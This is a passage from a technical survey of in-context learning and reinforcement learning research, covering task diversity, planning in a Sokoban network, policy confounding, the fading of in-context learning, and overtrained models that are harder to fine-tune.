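Even thousands of training tasks may be too similar to teach a general method. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each regression task as a direction from the centre of a sphere. Transformers trained on directions within a certain angle of one pole and were then tested on tasks near the opposite pole. When the training directions covered a small area, the transformers learned a specialised method that failed on distant tasks. Once the area extended about 120 degrees from the pole, they learned a method that worked over the whole sphere. This angle stayed about the same for tasks with more dimensions.

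*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that varied training can enable a model to solve kinds of task that could not have appeared in training. In that analysis, variety also made training faster, because the model first learned what the tasks had in common and then quickly learned their differences. Both studies use simple regression, where the distance between two tasks is easy to measure, but nobody has an equally clear measure for tasks like those in XLand.

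### Larger studies since 2025

Learning a new task from the actions and rewards in a sequence model's context is now often called in-context reinforcement learning. The main difficulty for researchers has been finding enough training tasks. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRL*, generated hundreds of thousands of tasks by randomising both where actions lead and which outcomes bring rewards. An agent trained this way can't rely on fixed routes, whereas the networks in the two-step task could. But *ICR-RL* (2025) points out that OmniRL works only in worlds with a limited set of discrete situations and actions, and needs an enormous amount of specialised training.

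In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer trained on many related tasks earned more reward than standard model-free agents given the same experience of a new task, and it also found shortcuts. Part of its advantage came from its earlier training, in which it had learned regularities that held across tasks, such as which action undoes another.

Robot tasks are a harder test because there are far fewer of them. Meta-World, a widely used set, has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or picking up an object. In its two main tests of meta-RL, ML10 and ML45, agents train on 10 or 45 tasks and are then tested on five new ones (*Meta-World+*, 2025). *Vintix* (2025) trained a model on 87 tasks from several such collections. The model improved by trial and error on some new tasks, but it could not yet handle tasks that differed significantly from those it trained on.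 It did no better than chance at picking an object from a bin, and worse than chance at a task with a kettle.

In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) did better by changing the agent's memory. Part of their network has temporary weights that the agent adjusts throughout an episode and resets at the start of the next, while a separate memory keeps a summary of each episode. This makes the distinction between learning in weights and learning in activity less clear, although the network's permanent weights stay fixed during the test. After a small amount of training, the agent succeeded more than half the time on the new tasks in both ML10 and ML45.

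But a method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) failed on all five new ML45 tasks. Its training included 45 tasks with 100 goals each, which makes 4,500 combinations but only 45 kinds of task. Counting combinations can therefore make training look more varied than it is.

Other recent work compares designs and training methods. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) trained models to imitate the whole learning history of other agents, including their early mistakes, so that the models would improve in the same way on a new task. A recurrent design called Mamba outperformed a transformer of similar size in four simulated robot settings, and harder tasks seemed to need a longer context. The new tasks differed from the training tasks only in the goal, such as a target's position or a running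 speed. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that adding estimates of future reward helped, especially when the training data came from poor performers. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) extends meta-RL to a language model.

These comparisons concern memory, context length, training data and method, and none isolates the effect of training the same agent for longer on the same tasks. The strongest evidence on that question still comes from the regression experiments.

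Most of this work tests agents with fixed weights. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) follows agents whose weights keep changing as they train on successive groups of new tasks. Training on slightly varied tasks helped them learn the later groups, but training on highly varied tasks made this harder. The variety that helps a network adapt through its activity may therefore make it harder to retrain.

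## Planning and fixed routes in agents trained on one kind of environment

The bandit networks and AdA had to work out which task they faced, because the rewards or rules changed between episodes. Many other agents train on a single game whose rules and goal never change, and their results have varied widely. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a network learned to form and revise plans. In some simple mazes, however, agents settled into a route and stopped using information they would need if something pushed them off it.

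### A network that solves box puzzles

A Sokoban puzzle is a grid with walls, boxes and targets. The player has to push every box onto a target but can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 of these puzzles with a model-free algorithm. They gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching through possible moves.

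The network's memory has the same layout as the puzzle, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update these numbers in turn, mainly by combining information from neighbouring squares. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, so information can spread across the board while the player stands still.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of puzzles it had never seen. An agent built to simulate future moves solved 84%. But a network with no memory between moves solved 96%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

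The effect of extra time is better evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle while the network kept running. The network received no new information and its weights did not change, but it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles. A fixed reaction to the starting position would not improve with time. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve with the extra steps, which suggests that the layout of the memory helped. The designers had not built in a planning method, but they had chosen a network well suited to a game in which everything happens between neighbouring squares.

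### Reading plans from the network's activity

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of the same design. Their network had trained for 250 million moves and solved 97.3% of unseen puzzles. They counted a network as planning if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

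They guessed that a planning network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could be "never" if the event would not happen. They looked for these facts by training linear probes, simple classifiers that make a prediction from a weighted sum of the network's activity. Each probe was trained to predict what the player would later do at one square, using only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

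The probes predicted box pushes well. In the middle layer, they scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed pushes. Probes given the contents of the square instead of the network's activity scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

Across the whole board, the predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some puzzles the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then found another target for one of them. Bush and colleagues interpret these corrections as signs that the network evaluates its plans, but this part of their evidence consists of selected examples.

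They also designed 200 puzzles in which the obvious first move was a mistake. A box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target earned an immediate reward but blocked the way to another box. The network solved none at its normal speed, but solved most after standing still for a few extra steps. In a similar set, it needed more extra time when the corridor was longer. This makes sense if the plan grows back from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

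### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the stored plans and watched what the player did. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 more in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. On the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction they wanted.

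With the probe's patterns, the player took the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer was changed. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 28% to 34%. For the box routes, the success rates were 56% to 81% with the probe's patterns and 4% to 32% with random ones.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult puzzles. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the puzzle. Changing the planned direction of the player worked only 7% of the time, so the plan for the boxes seems to guide behaviour much more than the plan for the player. When they stopped interfering, the network usually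 returned to a better plan.

Bush and colleagues also changed some puzzles while the network was solving them. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept its old plan. They suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop trying to improve them.

### When planning appeared in training

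Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The stored plans developed mostly in this period and became slightly more accurate over the remaining 200 million moves. Copies with clearer plans gained more from extra time, which supports the idea that the network was using that time to plan.

In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, most of the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then stayed level on hard puzzles but slowly shrank on medium ones.

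Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this decline reflects the network learning when to take extra time for itself, rather than habit replacing planning. If the network already takes the time it needs, giving it more will help less. At the start of some puzzles, the player walks in a small circle without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward, but the plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Holding the player still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

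### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the plans to particular weights. It found that some of the numbers stored for each square directly represent a future move in one direction. Certain weights extend a route by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

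The network had therefore learned part of a model of the game, including which square a push leads to, although its training algorithm was model-free. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6% when the researchers stopped the 59 sets of route values from carrying over between steps, and by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other sets. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks with different random starting points, but could not explain 21 of the 96 sets in the network they studied most closely.

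This is a narrower kind of planning than comparing complete plans by the reward each would bring. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a comparison and found no evidence of one. This may be because, according to the later analysis, the network usually takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, which tends to be the shorter one. The researchers in that analysis were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

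Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as an example of mesa-optimisation, the learned inner search that people argued over after the first meta-RL results. The case is stronger than in the two-step task, where latent-state inference could explain the agent's choices, because each Sokoban puzzle needs a new route and the researchers can identify the weights that build it. Whether this counts as optimisation depends on whether the term requires comparing plans by their expected reward.

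Other researchers can use this network to test methods of investigation. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban network to a group of AI research agents, but did not give them the paper by Bush and colleagues. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They did best at using probes to read the network's plans, but did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

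### How an agent becomes tied to its route

More training had a very different effect in *Bad Habits*, where Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe a problem they call policy confounding. An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. As the policy improves, the agent visits fewer situations, and some cues become reliable only because the agent always behaves the same way. The agent may then learn to rely on those cues and ignore the information that matters everywhere else.

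In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It can remember the signal. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. Two equally short paths lead through the maze, and a trained agent takes one after a green signal and the other after a purple one.

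Early in training, the agent may take either path after either signal, so it has to remember the signal to choose the right goal. Once it always takes the path that matches the signal, its location indicates which signal it received, so it can forget the signal after the first move and still reach the right goal every time.

A simple calculation shows how the incentive to remember disappears. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching path with probability *p*. If it then chooses the goal by location alone, its average payment at the goal is

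*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

An agent that remembers the signal always gets 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if ice in the middle of the maze always moves the agent to the other path.

| Chance of taking the matching path | Payment if the agent remembers | Payment if it goes by location | By location, with ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
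| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

As the agent becomes more consistent, forgetting the signal hurts its performance less in training but more if something moves the agent. When *p* reaches 1, remembering the signal has no advantage in training. The agent may still remember it, since remembering still works, but further training no longer protects the memory.

Suau and colleagues tested this with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from an agent's latest behaviour. They trained agents in the maze without ice and regularly tested them on the ice. Performance on the ice improved at first, then fell as the agents settled on their paths. The ice only took them to squares they could also have reached in the original maze.

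The same rise and fall occurred in two other gridworlds. In one, the agent always began near a key, collected it and took it to a door. When a test started the agent near the door instead, it went to the door without the key. In the other, the agent could always see its full position but learned to ignore which row it was in, because its usual route never left the top row. Being diverted into the bottom row then confused it. Policy confounding can therefore affect what an agent notices as well as what it remembers.

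Devaluation experiments measure a slightly different kind of habit from the one these agents show. Here the goal keeps its value, but the agent no longer identifies which goal it should reach. An agent that planned every step would make the same mistake if its model left out the signal. The closest parallel in animals may be Dhawan and colleagues' rats, which were slower to learn about digging material after being overtrained on smell.

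### Remedies for policy confounding

Most of the remedies that Suau and colleagues tried give the agent more varied experience. DQN, an algorithm that stores past experiences and keeps learning from them, performed well in both versions of each gridworld, provided its memory was large enough. With 100,000 stored experiences it continued to cope with the ice, but with only the latest 10,000 its performance there declined, because by then the agent had repeated the same paths for so long that they filled its memory.

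Random actions also helped. The agent with the smaller memory coped with the ice if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. PPO agents also coped if random moves replaced 20% of their actions. But random moves were not always enough in the gridworld with the key, probably because an agent that starts beside the key rarely reaches the door without the key. Exploration can also be dangerous outside a simulation.

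Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, examined a remedy that doesn't require new experiences. Some algorithms strengthen an action according to the total reward that follows it. Others use its advantage, meaning how much better that reward is than the average the agent expects in the situation. Suau shows that the advantage equals

(1 − *P*) × (*Q* − *Q*′)

Here *P* is how often this exact situation and action occur among all those that the network treats as the same. *Q* is the reward that follows, and *Q*′ is the average reward for the others. If an agent that relies on location sees a green signal on 99% of its visits to the green path, those visits have a weight of only 0.01. The rare visit with a purple signal has a weight of 0.99, so the agent can still learn from it that the signal matters.

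In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with being moved off their routes, while agents trained with total rewards did not. Using advantages can't be a complete solution, because PPO normally uses them and still failed in the earlier experiments. Suau found that the number of experiences in each update and the way the algorithm rescales advantages also affect what agents learn.

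All these results come from very small gridworlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how serious the problem is in realistic settings. They cite earlier reports, though, of agents that relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions to track their progress through a task.

### Why the results differ

Learning mainly from their own recent behaviour doesn't explain why only the PPO agents became tied to a route, because the Sokoban network learned that way too. Hidden information doesn't explain it either, because the agent could see everything in one of the gridworlds.

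A more likely explanation is that the agents differed in how often they could repeat a route. The network Bush and colleagues studied made 250 million moves over 900,000 puzzles, or about 278 per puzzle. An attempt lasted at most about 120 moves, and about 36 on average once the network was fully trained, so it probably attempted each puzzle two to eight times. A route from one puzzle rarely works in another, but the rules for pushing boxes are always the same, so weights that build routes from those rules are useful in every puzzle. The maze with the signal has one layout and two successful paths, so an agent can do perfectly in training by repeating them.

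Guez and colleagues varied the number of training puzzles but never trained a network on just one. Networks trained on 1,000 puzzles solved a smaller share of their training puzzles than networks trained on larger sets did, perhaps because larger sets contain more easy puzzles to start with. When trained on 10,000 puzzles, the network with three layers and three repeats had a solve rate 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen puzzles than on training puzzles. For a smaller network with one layer and no repeats, the gap was 33.5 points. The number of training tasks an agent needs to generalize may therefore depend on its design, as in the regression experiments on task variety.

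The gridworld agents used simpler networks without a grid-shaped memory, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference. A direct test would be to train the Sokoban network on one puzzle until it always takes the same route, then push it off that route.

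## Transformers in which longer training weakens adaptation

The gridworld agents lost their ability to cope with the ice while their scores in training stayed high. Transformers can lose in-context learning in much the same way. In the regression experiments, they lost it when they had few training tasks and could reduce their error by memorizing them. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found the same loss in a task that a network could solve from its context alone.

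Long training can also make a network's weights harder to retrain, which is a separate problem.

### Labels that never change

Singh and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. They gave 1,600 of the characters permanent labels. In training, a transformer received eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth drawing whose label it had to predict. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth. Another three shared a different character, so the transformer couldn't succeed by copying the most common label.

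The network could find a matching character in the context and copy its label, or it could store every character's label in its weights. Both methods gave the right answer on every training sequence, so the researchers needed separate tests to tell them apart. In the context test, the drawings showed only two characters, which received the labels 0 and 1 at random. Memorised labels were useless, and a network that ignored the context would be right half the time. In the memory test, characters kept their permanent labels, but the ninth character did not appear among the first eight, so the network could not copy its label from the context.

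Accuracy on the context test rose, peaked and then declined until in-context learning had largely disappeared. Meanwhile, training error kept falling and accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. Stephanie Chan and colleagues saw no decline when they trained the same kind of network on the same data in 2022, but they stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps.

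This result is closer to overtraining in rats than most network results are. Each character keeps its label for millions of steps, just as a rat's lever keeps delivering the same pellet, and the network shifts from using the evidence in its context to relying on a stored response. However, the context test changes which label is correct and leaves the value of each outcome unchanged, so it resembles reversal learning more than devaluation.

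### What delays the decline

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect, but training on more characters helped. Singh and colleagues compared a network trained on 12,800 characters (made by rotating and flipping the originals) with one trained on 1,600. Both trained on 256,000 drawings in total, but with more characters, the network's use of context peaked higher and declined more gradually, perhaps because it saw each character less often.

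Moderately uneven frequencies also helped. In ordinary language, the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. When the characters followed this pattern, the peak came much later and the decline was shallow. The network never learned to use context when the frequencies were much more uneven than this.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. At suitable strengths, it seemed to stop the decline for the length of the experiment. This suggests that networks can copy from context with smaller weights than they need to memorise the labels. But networks trained this way memorised few labels or none.

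Singh and colleagues think the two methods compete for space inside the network. In-context learning still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, which move information between positions, but it faded less when they penalised the feedforward layers, where earlier work suggests transformers store facts. They ran each experiment from only two random starting points, and none of their networks was a language model. In-context learning also faded when they replaced the drawings with word representations from the language model LLaMa, but the task was still to match items with labels.

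### Fast loss with unfamiliar words

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar loss in models trained on ordinary text. Someone who has never seen the words "gluck" and "wug" can still tell that "the gluck is wug" contains a noun followed by an adjective. Anand and colleagues call the same ability in a model structural in-context learning, because it depends on a word's place in the sentence and not on anything the model has learned about the word.

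Researchers examined copies of the MultiBERT language models saved at different points in training. For each copy, they trained a classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the activity in a middle layer, then tested it on sentences in which random numbers replaced the learned representations of the noun and adjective. Accuracy rose sharply early in the models' training but fell to chance by the end. They saw a similar loss in Pythia-1.4B, which, like chatbots, predicts the next word.

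With familiar words, the change was slower. Anand and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy in the middle layer with its accuracy at the input, where the model has not yet used any context. The middle layer's advantage shrank almost to nothing, and sooner for common words. This doesn't prove that the models stopped using context, because context adds little once a model knows that "dog" is a noun. Sentences such as "The happy is dog" are better evidence, because they put words where a different part of speech belongs. As training continued, the classifier increasingly labeled these words by their usual part of speech and ignored their position. These later answers may not be mistakes, though, since "happy" is normally an adjective.

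To keep the model able to use context for unfamiliar words, Anand and colleagues used active forgetting, a method that Chen and colleagues had developed. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in an embedding table. Active forgetting resets the whole table to random values at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps, so the rest of the network repeatedly has to process words without learned information about them. In an artificial language of 10,000 words, this preserved near-perfect performance on unseen words but prevented the network from memorising common ones. When the researchers stopped the resets partway through training, the network memorised common words and still used context for rare and unseen ones. L2 regularisation did not preserve this ability to use context.

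An already trained model can also learn to handle unseen words. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, for 2,000 more steps while replacing about 10% of the words with random representations. The model became much better at a simple logic problem containing an unseen word, while ordinary training on the same text left its accuracy low. Nobody in this work tried using forgetting throughout the training of a large model.

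### Networks that keep using their context

In-context learning doesn't always fade. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (2024), Chan, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks where, as in the Omniglot experiment, either in-context or in-weight learning could give a perfect score. In a task with artificial patterns and one labelled example in the context, in-context learning did not decline after millions of steps. In a version with Omniglot drawings and two labelled examples, it weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear.

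The first result is a real exception, but the task was unusually easy. The single example always belonged to the right class, so the network only had to copy the one label it was given, whereas the Omniglot network had to work out which of two labels to copy. Chan and colleagues also suspect that the results differ because the tasks differ in how hard it is to use context.

In their theory, a network has one predictor that relies on memory and another that relies on context, and it learns to use whichever makes fewer errors for each kind of input. The memory predictor improves every time a class appears. The context predictor becomes useful much sooner, but irrelevant examples cause some errors that further training can't remove. Daw, Niv and Dayan gave a similar explanation of habits in rats, in which practice makes stored values more reliable but can't remove the errors in planning.

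In an invented example, memory has an error of 10/*n* after a character has appeared *n* times, while context has a constant error of 0.01. Memory becomes more accurate than context after 1,000 appearances. A character that appears once in every 100 sequences reaches that point after 100,000 sequences, but one that appears once in every 10,000 needs 10 million. The theory therefore predicts that a network will stop using context for common characters long before it stops for rare ones.

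Most of Chan and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes, and it persisted in the artificial task when they added enough noise to make memory unreliable. One exception was an experiment with very noisy Omniglot drawings, where the transformer stopped using context even though a network trained to rely on memory never became more accurate than one trained to rely on context.

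Relying on memory can also be the better policy. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the example's label and the answer each have an independent probability *p* of being wrong. Copying the example's label fails when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.1, copying fails 18% of the time, while always giving the character's usual label fails only 10% of the time. But if the same mistake affects both the example and the answer, copying is always right.

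Chan and colleagues also showed that memorised facts can override context in a language model. They retrained Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on eight facts about where people live. They then told the model that each person lived in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked where the person lived. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, but the retrained model did so only four times. Its other answers were two memorised cities and two different invented names. Because the retraining covered only a few facts, the result doesn't show what longer training on varied text would do.

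### What replaces in-context learning

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. The network was given two labelled drawings, one of which always matched the drawing it had to label. It ended up using both memory and context, although the researchers had expected memory to replace context. It had learned which label belonged to each character, but could output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context.

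Additional tests revealed the hybrid. In the table, the network has to label character A. Characters A and B always had the labels 24 and 25 in training.

| Labels shown in the context | Copying from context | Memory alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 24, B is 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| A is 0, B is 1 | 0 | Guesses | Guesses |
| C is 26, D is 27 | Fails | 24 | Fails |
| C is 24, D is 27 | Guesses | 24 | 24 |
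| A is 25, B is 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The network's answers matched the copying column at first and the hybrid column later. By the end of training, it was right 98.7% of the time when the correct label appeared beside the wrong character, as in the fourth row. In the last row, which is the closest to a reversal, the trained network gave the old label even though the context showed that the labels had swapped.

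The two strategies shared most of their components. In a network that copies, the first layer attaches a record of each drawing to the label after it. The second layer finds the label whose record matches the new drawing and copies it. As training continued, the first layer stopped attending to the drawings and processed each label by itself. The second layer hardly changed, but it now selected the label that the network had memorized for the new drawing. Freezing the first layer at any point stopped the network from changing strategy.

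This sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a network that already used the hybrid strategy. As the hybrid strategy slowly develops, it therefore seems to help copying emerge before replacing it. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

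They also found a way to make in-context learning last. Copying normally requires the network to recognise that two different drawings show the same character. When the context contained the exact drawing the network had to label, copying became more reliable and did not fade. The same change worked in the 12-layer network from 2023, although in-context learning had not fully faded in the comparison network by the end of that run. Words in text often recur in identical form, which is some reason to expect in-context learning to last longer in language models.

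### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the decline by a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. A general method is simple, so a network tends to learn it first. Memorised tasks fit the training data better, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. In simplified form, the balance between them is

log odds of using memory = γ*N*^(1−α)*L* − *C*

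Here *N* is the number of training steps, *L* is how much better memory fits the training data, and *C* is the cost of its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the network accumulates evidence. Memory takes over when the two terms are equal, at

*N* = (*C*/γ*L*)^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks raises *C*, because the network would have a longer list to memorise, and lowers *L*, because the two methods' predictions become more alike. If α is 0.5 and extra tasks double *C* and halve *L*, the time before memory takes over becomes 16 times as long. In the urn experiments, this time did grow faster than the number of tasks. The formula implies that in-context learning could last indefinitely if *L* becomes small enough. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar split in its calculations, where the error on new data rose with longer training on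 10 tasks but kept falling with 100.

These accounts don't yield a simple prediction about model size. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the feedforward layers made transformers memorise more, as if they were penalised less for complexity. In the 2023 experiments, widening the representation that passes between layers made in-context learning decline more gradually. Both findings could be right, because wider feedforward layers add room for memorised information, while a wider representation may reduce competition between the two strategies.

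Text contains an enormous variety of tasks and many rare words, so a large language model should lose in-context learning slowly, if at all. It may still come to rely on memory for the facts it sees most often. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the variety of language might explain why nobody had reported a general loss of in-context learning in large models. They also warned that developers who train small models on more and more text might not notice the loss, because training error would keep falling.

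### Agents that stop learning new games

In-context learning can fade while the weights remain easy to change. In the opposite problem, called loss of plasticity, further training has less and less effect. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in Rainbow, an agent that performs well on single Atari games. Rainbow played five games in a fixed order, for 20 million frames each, then repeated the cycle. The researchers never reset its weights.

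The agent did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most games, it learned more slowly and usually ended with a lower score, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving. An agent that forgot everything between visits but could still learn normally would have done better. The same happened with cycles of ten games and with DQN, an older algorithm.

By the agent's tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although its errors were still large. This was partly because the network's units output zero whenever their total input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero passes back no signal for adjusting its incoming weights. The share of active units in the layers near the output fell below 1%, so most of the weights there received almost no correction.

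Repetition alone did not produce this effect. An agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames still changed its weights 75% as much as it had at the start. The damage came from switching between very different games, whereas Harlow's monkeys and the mice experienced with reversals got better at learning as their problems changed. The similarity of the tasks may matter. When Rainbow cycled through variants of a single game, it got worse at Breakout, but it relearned the variants of Freeway faster each time and mostly maintained its performance in Space Invaders.

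Abbas and colleagues largely solved the problem by replacing each unit's output with a pair, one for positive input and one for negative input, so that one of the two is almost always active. The agent then learned at least as well on later visits as on its first. But it still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it over millions of frames. They ran each experiment only five times because some took 50 days, and they present the results as showing that the original problem can happen, not that it always does.

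### Language models that become harder to fine-tune

Language models usually train in two stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of text gives the model general abilities, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples then teaches it to follow instructions or do a particular job. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training. They measured training in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

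Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pre-training performed better. After fine-tuning on instructions, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It did no better than a copy pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. When the model was fine-tuned to handle images, longer pre-training kept improving its performance on images but made it lose more of its other abilities.

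A model with seven billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models might not have this problem, or this one might not have been trained long enough for its size. It was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues mention that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, but nobody knows whether this ratio determines when the decline begins.

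To find the cause, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights, or fine-tuning with the same learning rate, did more damage to models with more pre-training. They then chose the best learning rate for each model on each of six fine-tuning tasks. Even then, very long pre-training eventually worsened performance on the new task in two of the six tasks, and on the original kind of text in four.

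Their mathematical analysis uses a simple network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ², but noise added later disrupts what was learned and increases the expected error by 2*d*γ²σ, where *d* is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. If *d* is 10 and γ is 0.1, learning a pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the error by 0.25 and the noise adds back 0.1, so the network still benefits. For a pattern of strength 0.1, learning lowers the error by 0.01 and the noise adds 0.02. Further pre-training on such weak patterns therefore improves the network before the noise is added but makes it worse afterward.

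### Is the amount of text to blame?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the main cause is the drop in learning rate that developers usually make towards the end of pre-training, not the amount of text. With a learning rate of η, training tends to keep the network's sharpness (how steeply its error curves upwards as the weights move from their current values) below about 2/η. Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore raises this limit from 200 to 2,000. The weights can then settle somewhere much sharper, where a fine-tuning step of ordinary size does more harm.

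The best evidence comes from two models whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training. Their sharpness stayed level during that period and jumped once the rate began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This is a correlation, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and most of their models had only one to three billion parameters.

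The amount of text may still play a part. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, yet those trained on more text were still more sensitive. However, a longer schedule also includes more steps at low rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of more text from that of low learning rates.

Both groups found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models with the same error on the fine-tuning examples, those fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. But Springer and colleagues found that a very low rate can stop a model from learning the new task well. Rofin and colleagues add that developers could keep the learning rate higher during pre-training or shorten the period in which it falls.

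Heavily pre-trained language models are harder to fine-tune for a different reason than the Atari agent. The agent's weights hardly responded to new training, whereas Rofin and colleagues found that the activity of these language models changed more during fine-tuning than that of less trained ones. They describe them as more plastic, because the models take on new features easily and lose old ones. This makes it hard for a developer to add a skill without damaging others.

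### Adapting in context while resisting retraining

A model can adapt well in context and still be hard to retrain. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it does, so it may barely improve them or easily damage them.

Further training may barely improve the Adaptive Agent's weights, since a fresh network that imitated a partly trained agent went on to learn better than the original did. Retraining can also easily do damage. Memorising eight facts was enough to make Gemini Nano sometimes ignore information in its context. If longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to fine-tuning, it could make the model better at using context beforehand but cause it to lose more of that ability afterwards. Neither Springer and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues tested this prediction directly.

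The failure most like a rat's habit, though still not a close match, is that of the transformer that keeps giving a character's old label after the labels swap. It memorised a response that was correct throughout training, and it keeps giving that response even when the context shows a different answer. The Atari agent is less similar because it lost the ability to learn, while an overtrained rat that finds bad food in the tray can still learn to stop pressing. A heavily pre-trained language model also differs from the rat, because it loses old abilities too easily instead of holding on to an old response too firmly.

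## Language models when a learned answer or tool stops working

Language models might keep giving answers they learned from text after those answers stop being right, as the small transformer did with its old labels. The strongest models, which have usually had the most training, might do this most often.

Researchers have tested this by changing labels, quotations, puzzles, sorting rules and tools. Each change affects which response is right but not how valuable the outcome is, so the tests are closer to reversal learning than to devaluation.

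### Swapped labels

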